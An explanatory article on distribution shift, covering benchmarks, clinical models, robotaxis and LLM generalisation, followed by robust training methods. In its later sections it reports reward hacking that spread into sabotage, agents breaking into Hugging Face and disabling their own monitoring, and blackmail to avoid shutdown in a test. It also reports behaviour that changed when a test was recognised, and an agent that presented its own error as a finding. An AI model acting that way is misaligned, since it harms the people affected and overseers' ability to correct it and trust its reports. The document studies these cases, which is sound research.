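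Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in accuracy, so none of these figures is an estimate of the typical loss. They also list realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and predicting ratings from new users' reviews. Training methods designed to close the gaps they found mostly failed to do so.

### Why the better model usually stays better

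People choosing between models usually have only in-distribution scores. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how well those scores guide that choice, using more than 3,000 models that ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. For each shift, they plotted every model's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy on the shifted data.

On many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line once the researchers had converted each accuracy to a probit, the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. For 219 ImageNet models tested on Recht and colleagues' pictures, the line had an R² of 0.996, so the 2019 pattern held up in a much larger set of models. R² was 0.984 for satellite images. For animals photographed by new cameras, it was 0.88 among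 models pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.54 among models trained from scratch. In the cases the researchers examined, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

The line differs from the one that equal accuracy on the old and new data would give. Suppose a shift lowers every model's accuracy by 0.4 on the probit scale. A model with 80% in-distribution accuracy then falls to 67%, and one with 95% falls to 89%. The loss shrinks from 13 points to 6, so the 15-point gap between the models on the old data widens to 22 points on the new data. A constant drop on the probit scale would produce the pattern that Recht and colleagues saw, in which better models lost less accuracy.

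Ben-David and colleagues' bound does not predict such regularity, since it limits how far the two accuracies can differ but allows any scatter within the limit. The cow and camel example suggests when to expect a line. If every classifier follows the animal's shape and some read shapes better than others, then accuracy in training and deployment rises together. Now suppose that they all read shapes equally well but differ in the share w of pictures for which they follow the background instead. Their accuracy is

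training: 0.75 + 0.15w

deployment: 0.75 − 0.65w

Each point of accuracy gained in training now lowers accuracy in deployment by more than four points. A real collection of models contains both kinds of variation, and the slope depends on which is larger.

### Where the relation fails

Tissue slides were the clearest exception Miller and colleagues found to the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so the random seed does not fully explain it. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread considerably, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. The correlation was also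 weak for some artificial changes, such as adding random noise to the pixels.

The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can even become negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the combination of noisy data and nuisance features, which carry no real signal, can be enough to cause this. They also proved a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of linear classifiers under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features. Simplicity bias can contribute by leading models to rely on shortcuts.

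### What an average can hide

A positive correlation over all the new cases does not rule out a reversal among some of them. Suppose that 90% of deployment pictures resemble the training pictures and 10% come from the region where cows live on dry land. A classifier that relies on the background is right in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, which averages to 82%. A classifier that relies on shape is right in 75% of each group. The background classifier is more accurate in training and on average in deployment, but far less accurate in the dry region.

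Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in standard benchmarks, including two datasets from WILDS. For each benchmark, they trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which out-of-distribution cases each one got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of those cases on which the models with the best in-distribution accuracy did worst.

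The researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was +0.86 over the whole fifth collection. On a subset of 55,000 of its images (77%), the correlation was −0.60, so models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on that subset. Other benchmarks also had subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, which made up around half of the online comments in a test of toxicity detection, a quarter of the wildlife photographs, and 6% of the pictures in a test on sketches.

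A search through so many cases might find a negative correlation by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models they had not used to choose it. The correlation stayed negative, and in the X-ray test it did so even when the two groups of models had unrelated designs, though its strength changed. Difficulty alone does not explain the result, because the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong.

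The harm from the reversal is harder to judge, because a correlation gives a relationship's direction and consistency but not its size. Suppose each extra point of in-distribution accuracy lowers accuracy on the 77% of images by 0.2 points. A model with five points more in-distribution accuracy would be only one point worse on those images, and average accuracy would still rise if each extra point raised accuracy on the remaining 23% by more than 0.67 points. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. However, the models at the bottom of a ranking may be only slightly worse than the rest.

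The affected patients are also hard to describe. The X-ray subset differed from the full collection in sex, race and some clinical findings, but some of the differences were modest. For example, one category of pleural abnormality applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full collection. A hospital could not easily use a difference like this to decide which patients need a different model. Attempts to use language models to describe the subsets of ordinary photographs gave inconsistent results.

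Models that match images to text without any training on the task showed no reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, since both sets of images may have been equally new to these models, or equally familiar if their training data included the public datasets. In the preprint, they wrote that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of combining different cases, but in the later published abstract they wrote only that it can be one.

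### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Benchmarks let researchers change the conditions while holding the task fixed, but in a working hospital the definition of the right answer may change too. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis.

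The comparison does not isolate the change of hospital, because Epic and the Michigan team measured accuracy differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic was not wrong but had answered a less useful question. The model also used antibiotics as an input, and these, like the surgical ink in the skin cancer images, can be a sign that a doctor already suspects the disease.

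*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the external evaluations of this and other Epic models.

| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside studies | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
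| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Death within the period relevant to end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The deterioration model lost almost no AUC on average, while three others lost more than 0.1. Some of the lowest results come from unusual groups of patients. The 0.51 for readmission, for example, comes from 467 patients who were receiving antibiotics outside hospital. The sepsis results are less easily explained by unusual patients, because nine of the eleven come from a single study of general admissions at networked hospitals, and those nine range from 0.54 to 0.72.

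Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran in the background on the same patients. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the local adjustment rather than the new design, because no site used the new version without adjusting it.

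Even with the adjustment, the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, on a scale from 0 to 100. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise far more alerts than it expected. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The evaluation left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

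According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Which kind of shift occurs in tables of records

Hospital records, loan applications and census returns are all tabular data. The 2024 paper on language-model embeddings mentioned earlier holds that concept shift is the more common kind of shift in such data, but the evidence is limited. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted that researchers had given little attention to shifts in tabular data, even though such data is widely used for credit scoring and diagnosis. It named only one notable earlier benchmark, in which two of five tasks were tabular.

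Different rates of sepsis cannot be the only reason AUC varied across the nine networked hospitals. AUC doesn't depend on how common a disease is, so a pure label shift would leave it unchanged, but it varied by 0.18, with margins of error of about 0.02 or less.

Covariate shift and concept shift both remain possible. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis patients already have when they arrive, and that large referral centres see more complex patients. If the records capture those differences, this is a covariate shift. But hospitals also differ in when they order tests and antibiotics, so the same record may indicate a different risk at each hospital, which would be a concept shift. Telling which matters more would require comparing how often patients with the same recorded values turn out to have sepsis at different hospitals.

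### Two systems measured in use

A trial in the place of use avoids much of this uncertainty, because its result already reflects any accuracy the system loses there. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports such a trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden, comparing screening by radiologists with AI support to screening by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without raising more false alarms.

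The 80.5% is a share of the cancers found either at screening or before the next one. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the two groups were the same size, these figures imply that screening with AI found about 29% more cancers. Most of the rise in the detection rate therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening, some of which might not have caused symptoms before the next appointment.

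The trial supports using this system in Swedish screening. It does not measure how much accuracy the AI lost when it moved from its training data to Swedish patients, because it tested radiologists and software together. It also does not establish how well the system would work with other scanners or another population.

Waymo's driverless cars have a much longer record in use. The company found that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). On November 11, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, paused driverless freeway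 rides nationwide for the second time that year.

The two facts are compatible because an average over miles contains little information about rare situations. If freeway closures made up one mile in 100,000, for instance, the whole record would include only 2,700 miles of them. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone also adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, however serious the mistake.

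It is unclear whether unfamiliar conditions caused the cars' error. The layout of cones and signs may have differed from anything in the training data. The cars may also have recognised an ordinary closure but planned the wrong response, or relied on an outdated map. A defect in a single vehicle is probably not the cause, since several cars made the same error. Investigators could narrow down the possibilities by checking the cars' logs of what they detected and counting similar closures in the training data and on earlier drives.

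## Language models and agents outside their training conditions

Waymo can count the freeway closures in its training data. A count like that is less informative for a large language model, a network that learns to continue text and then gets further training as an assistant. Its training data cover much of the internet, so they include almost any topic a user raises. More often, the combination of topics is new. Among 1,000 programming libraries there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible sets of three. The training data may contain thousands of examples of each of the three libraries in a user's project but none that combines them.

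Tools, users, task lengths and dates can be unfamiliar too. A company may connect the model to software it finished last month, and its staff may send half-written requests about documents that no outsider has seen. An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, may work for hours, but people rarely publish step-by-step records of work that long. The world also changes after the training data end. When a library renames a function, code that used to be right becomes wrong, which is an example of concept shift.

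An agent also produces part of its own input. Each action changes the files or web pages it receives next, so one odd step can put it in a situation unlike any training example, as forced detours did with the taxi models.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular request is in-distribution. Training a classifier to separate training inputs from deployment inputs requires samples of both, and leading developers don't publish their training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, name this as a limit on their own work. Even outsiders who had the data would have to decide how similar an example must be to count as familiar. For instance, the data may include the method for solving a textbook problem but not the same problem with new numbers.

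Researchers therefore use substitutes. One is the publication date, since a problem published after the training cutoff cannot be in the training data, although a similar one can. Another is how common a text is. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4, then a leading model, could decode a simple cipher. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same in both cases.

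### Altering familiar problems

A more controlled method is to take a well-known problem and change a detail that shouldn't matter. If the two versions are equally hard, a drop in accuracy is evidence that the model relies on the familiar wording. The second ImageNet test could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested language models on altered school mathematics problems in *GSM-Symbolic*. Accuracy fell when they changed only the numbers in a problem, and much further when they added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on the first day, 58 on the second and twice the first day's number on the third, but five of the third day's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Remarks of this kind cut accuracy by up to 65%. For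 o1-preview, the strongest model tested, accuracy fell from about 95% to 77%. In most school exercises every number matters, so using all of them is a good shortcut. The extra remark may also make the problem slightly harder for anyone, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

Newer models have replaced those ones and have different weaknesses. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual review, found that models can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot reliably tell the time (quoted in VentureBeat). *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) found that by November Anthropic's newest model was still uneven in ability, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts.

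ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small games that are meant to be unfamiliar. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 99.9%. OpenAI raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, by changing two settings so that it kept its previous reasoning and compressed long histories, so a low score can come partly from how the testers ran the model. Even a near-perfect score does not show how a model would do on a new kind of game, because developers can practise on similar games once the format is public.

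### Reasoning as a pattern from the training data

Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues propose that these steps reproduce patterns from the training data, and so help only to the extent that a new problem resembles those in the training data.

To control the training data completely, the researchers trained networks from scratch on letter-string puzzles built from two operations. ROT replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. SHIFT moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the network has to write out the intermediate string and the answer.

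On combinations from the training data, the networks got every puzzle right. On a new combination of the same two operations, they got 0.01% right. The errors had a pattern:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROT–ROT, ROT–SHIFT, SHIFT–ROT | SHIFT–SHIFT | 100% | 0.01% |
| ROT–SHIFT | SHIFT–ROT | 0% | 100% |

In the first case, the networks followed the most similar combination from training, which gave the right first step but the wrong result. In the second, they carried out the combination from training. The final answer is right because the order doesn't affect it (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), but the intermediate step is wrong.

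Networks trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to match the training length. Inserting one meaningless symbol into the question also reduced accuracy. Networks with 62,000 parameters and networks with 3 billion behaved similarly.

The researchers also found that a network learned the new combination quickly when about 15 in 100,000 training examples contained it. They take this as further evidence that closeness to the training data determines the outcome. The training data may instead have been underspecified. Three combinations give little evidence that the operations are meant to combine freely, and a few examples of the fourth show that they are.

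Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. If B is the largest possible loss on one case, n is the number of training cases and Δ is the largest difference between how often training and test inputs fall in any given set, then with probability 1 − δ

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

This bound gives the argument little support, so the claim depends on the experiments. No puzzle with a new combination occurs in training, so Δ is 1 and the bound is above B, which rules out no result. The last term, like the guarantee from a held-out test, also requires a rule fixed in advance. A program that just memorises 10,000 training cases does not meet this requirement, and the formula with B = 1, Δ = 0 and δ = 0.05 would wrongly cap its test loss at 1.2%.

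Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software, replied that a toy model cannot support broad conclusions about reasoning models. One of his reasons is that reasoning probably requires language, which networks trained on strings of letters don't have. The current version of the paper partly meets this objection, because Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on their puzzles and found similar trends. But this too tests a skill learned from a narrow set of puzzles, so it is weaker evidence about skills learned from millions of varied problems.

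A 2025 study of openly available reasoning models, described in Quanta Magazine (2026), found that between 30% and 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. This is further evidence that the steps may be a poor record of how a model reaches its answer, though the answer can still be right on a new problem.

### What the proofs of open problems add

In 2026, AI systems solved many previously unsolved problems. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

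The model cannot have copied the solution, because none existed yet. A new proof is usually a new arrangement of mostly known steps, the condition in which the small networks scored 0.01%. The claim that language models reason well only near their training examples is therefore wrong for the strongest models, at least if "near" has its ordinary meaning. If "near" included every new arrangement of known steps, the claim would predict almost nothing.

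The proofs are weaker evidence about reliability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) puts the number of problems given to the model at about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them, which is a very high rate for open problems. But mathematicians can check a proof and discard the failures, whereas someone who asks an assistant to summarise a contract gets one answer and may have no quick way to check it. Mathematics may also be unusually well covered in training, because developers can generate practice problems and mark the answers automatically. Zhao and colleagues' result could still apply to skills that a model has practised only in a narrow form.

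### Benchmark scores and real work

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and also tests models on tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong followed this up with *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and again none met the employee standard.

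Hong and colleagues count a task scored at 65% as failed because someone still has to find and fix the faults. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently with 65% probability, only about 1% of its work would need no correction. With 93% probability, about half of its work would need none.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models. By contrast, Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

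Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, The Decoder reports. The best agent matched the professional in 2.5% of projects when the index came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newer models also had better supporting software, so improvements in the models explain only part of the rise.

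OpenAI has estimated how often its own agents finished, without human help, research tasks that its staff gave them. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on November 18, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

| Type of task | Period | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | March 2026 | 23% |
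| Would take a person two to four hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March does not isolate an improvement in the agents.

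None of the studies establishes that distribution shift explains all these gaps. Hong and colleagues give two reasons that fit this explanation. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks. But real tasks may also be harder, and a standard that requires every part to be right is stricter than an average score. Code that runs models for users might be difficult even for an agent trained extensively on it. Separating the causes would require a comparison like the one in WILDS, with a second model trained on this kind of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter most to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

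### Robots among unfamiliar objects

The effect of new conditions is easier to isolate with robots, because researchers can change a scene one element at a time. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of a standard set of simulated tasks, including object layout, lighting, background, camera angle and the robot's starting position. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, with camera angle and starting position among the most damaging. Rewording the instructions made little difference because, as further tests showed, the models tended to ignore them altogether.

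The training data help to explain this fragility. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) point out that developers train such models mostly on successful demonstrations, which people record by operating the robot in confined settings. The data contain few examples of a half-dropped cup or a missed grip, so a small error can put the robot in a state it wasn't trained on, where it makes a larger error. Suppose a task takes 100 movements and each has a 1% chance of going slightly wrong. A robot that never recovers from an error would finish about 37% of its attempts (0.99^100), while one that recovers from nine errors in ten would finish about 90%. Zheng and colleagues collected a model's own failures and used them to steer its movements away from similar failures, which improved success in both familiar and unfamiliar settings.

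### Keeping the skill and pursuing the wrong goal

A system can stay fully competent in new conditions but use its skills for something its designers did not want. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where "goal" means the outcome that the system's actions reliably bring about. It differs from a loss of competence, such as when a robot drops a cup.

The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). They trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent runs and jumps past monsters and pits, and is rewarded for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles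 skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

"Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward in training, so the training scores could not distinguish them. The score in the new levels could not distinguish an agent that ran to the end without the coin from one that played badly, because an agent that falls into a pit also misses the coin. The researchers told the two apart by looking at where the agent went. When they placed the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it less often.

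Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. If the coin is elsewhere in one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training that maximises the average gives only a weak signal to correct it. They prove that an agent can nearly maximise the average and still have the wrong goal, but not if it nearly minimises the worst shortfall on any kind of level. In their experiments with simple grid worlds, existing methods for minimising the worst shortfall led to misgeneralisation less often but did not always find the ideal solution.

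The closest successor with language models is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem, and then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had trained it to do. Safety training with ordinary chat questions then produced good behaviour in chat-style tests, but when the model worked as an agent it was still competent and still behaved badly. More varied safety training helped. Because the researchers deliberately supplied the cheating methods, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

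In several incidents in 2026, capable agents also did things nobody wanted. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. In October, OpenAI described two internal agents that had weakened its safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. Lack of skill did not cause either incident, but the accounts do not show that a difference between training and deployment was the cause. A reward that favoured such behaviour during training would have the same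 result without any such difference.

### Behaviour in tests and in ordinary use

One weakness of tests for this kind of behaviour is that a model may be able to tell them from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that can recognise tests does not necessarily behave differently in them.

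Other studies from 2025 found that some models behaved differently when they judged that they were being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), models acted as a company's email agent and discovered that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. This is only a correlation, because whatever led the model to one statement or the other could also have affected whether it blackmailed him.

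In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also varied how much the model's written reasoning treated the situation as a test. More awareness of testing reduced covert actions and less awareness increased them, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

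If 1,000 independent test conversations contain no covert action, the true rate in conversations of that kind is very probably below 0.3%. This bound applies to real conversations only if the model treats them the same way as the tests. A developer can make the tests more realistic or sample conversations from real use. Sampling from real use avoids staged situations, but a bad action can then do real harm before anyone notices it.

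## Training methods meant to keep accuracy in new environments

Most of the prediction systems described so far came from ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, which pools all the labelled cases and minimises the average error. Several families of methods change this procedure to help accuracy carry over to new conditions. They need extra information, such as a sample of deployment inputs or a record of which hospital each image came from, and they all assume that something stays the same under the new conditions.

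### Weighting cases by how common they are in deployment

Importance weighting is the correction for covariate shift from the clinic example. It needs a sample of deployment inputs but no deployment labels. Each training case gets a weight

w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

and the algorithm picks the rule with the lowest weighted error,

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · [h is wrong on case i]

where the bracket is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For a fixed rule, this equals Err(h; Q) on average over possible training samples. But a single sample can be far off if it contains few of the cases that are common in deployment.

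Suppose that half the patients in deployment are children, and that a rule is wrong for 30% of children and 10% of adults. Its deployment error is 20%. If children make up a share p of the training data, each child gets a weight of 0.5/p, and the variance of the weighted estimate is

(0.075/p + 0.025/(1 − p) − 0.04)/n

The first term grows without limit as p shrinks. With 10,000 training cases, the figures are:

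| Children in the training data | Weight per child | Number of children | Standard deviation of the estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5,000 | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 5 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 2.7 points |
| 0.1% | 500 | 10 | 8.7 points |

In the last row, ten children carry half the total weight, so training may fit their peculiarities.

Large networks have a different problem, because the effect of importance weights can fade during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but for most ratios the result eventually became indistinguishable from training without weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments on a small scale and reached the same conclusion. According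 to *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021), the effect fades when a network can separate the training classes completely. Once it gets every training case right, there are hardly any errors left for the weights to multiply. Penalising large parameter values restores some of the effect, but how much the importance weights matter then depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

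### Making features look the same in every domain

Another family of methods aims to reduce the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound by training a network to produce features with the same distribution in every domain. These methods require knowing which domain each case came from, and some also use unlabelled deployment inputs. In domain-adversarial training (DANN), a second network is trained to identify the domain from the features, while the first is trained to prevent this. CORAL, a simpler method, matches the features' means and covariances across domains.

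Matching the features across domains can do harm when the domains differ in how common each answer is. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and NIH differed by 33 percentage points. If the features had the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier using them would flag the same share q of patients at each. Its error rate at a hospital is at least the gap between q and the true pneumonia rate there, so the two error rates would add up to at least 33 points. Matching the features would remove the divergence but raise the best joint error.

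A variant avoids this problem by matching the features separately within each class. But *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that it still fails if the mix of cases within a class changes, for example if one hospital's pneumonia cases are more severe.

### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training needs a group label for every training case. Instead of the average error, it minimises the largest error in any group:

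minimise over h: max over groups g of Err(h; g)

The best-known version, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), gives more weight to groups with larger errors as training proceeds.

Waterbirds, a standard test, is a set of artificial pictures in four groups, one for each combination of a land bird or waterbird with a background of land or water. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that 4,555 birds in the training data have their usual background and 240 do not, and that the smallest group has only 56 pictures. A classifier could score 95% on these data by using only the background. After ordinary training, accuracy in the worst group was 73.8%. Worst-group training has to account for the 56 pictures, and Kirichenko and colleagues report that Group DRO had the best results on several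 benchmarks of this kind.

The result of worst-group training depends on the choice of groups. Suppose the groups are two regions instead of combinations of bird and background, and the background correctly predicts the bird in 90% of one region's pictures and 80% of the other's. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, under certain conditions, minimising the worst group's error is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the groups' errors. In any weighted mix of these two regions, the background is right at least 80% of the time, which makes it more accurate than a shape clue that is right 75% of the time. Worst-group training would therefore keep relying on the background.

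### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the difference between 90% and 80% as evidence that the background is unreliable. It needs labelled data from several environments and a record of which case came from which. It looks for features Φ for which the same classifier w is the best one in every environment:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every environment e

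where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. This is very hard to solve directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖²]

Here w is a single number that multiplies the network's output, and ∇ is the slope of the loss as w changes. If a slightly larger or smaller w would lower the loss in some environment, the slope in that environment is not zero and training penalises the network. The setting λ controls the size of the penalty.

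In the two regions above, the best log-odds from the background alone are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in one and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the other. No single output is best in both, so a network that relies on the background is penalised. The best log-odds from shape are 1.10 in both regions, so a network that uses only shape is not penalised.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* tested the method on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, but the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

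| Training method | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM thus recovered most of what a network could achieve without seeing colour. But the result depended on careful tuning. According to *Fishr* (2021), the settings, including a λ of about 91,257, came from a random search over 50 trials.

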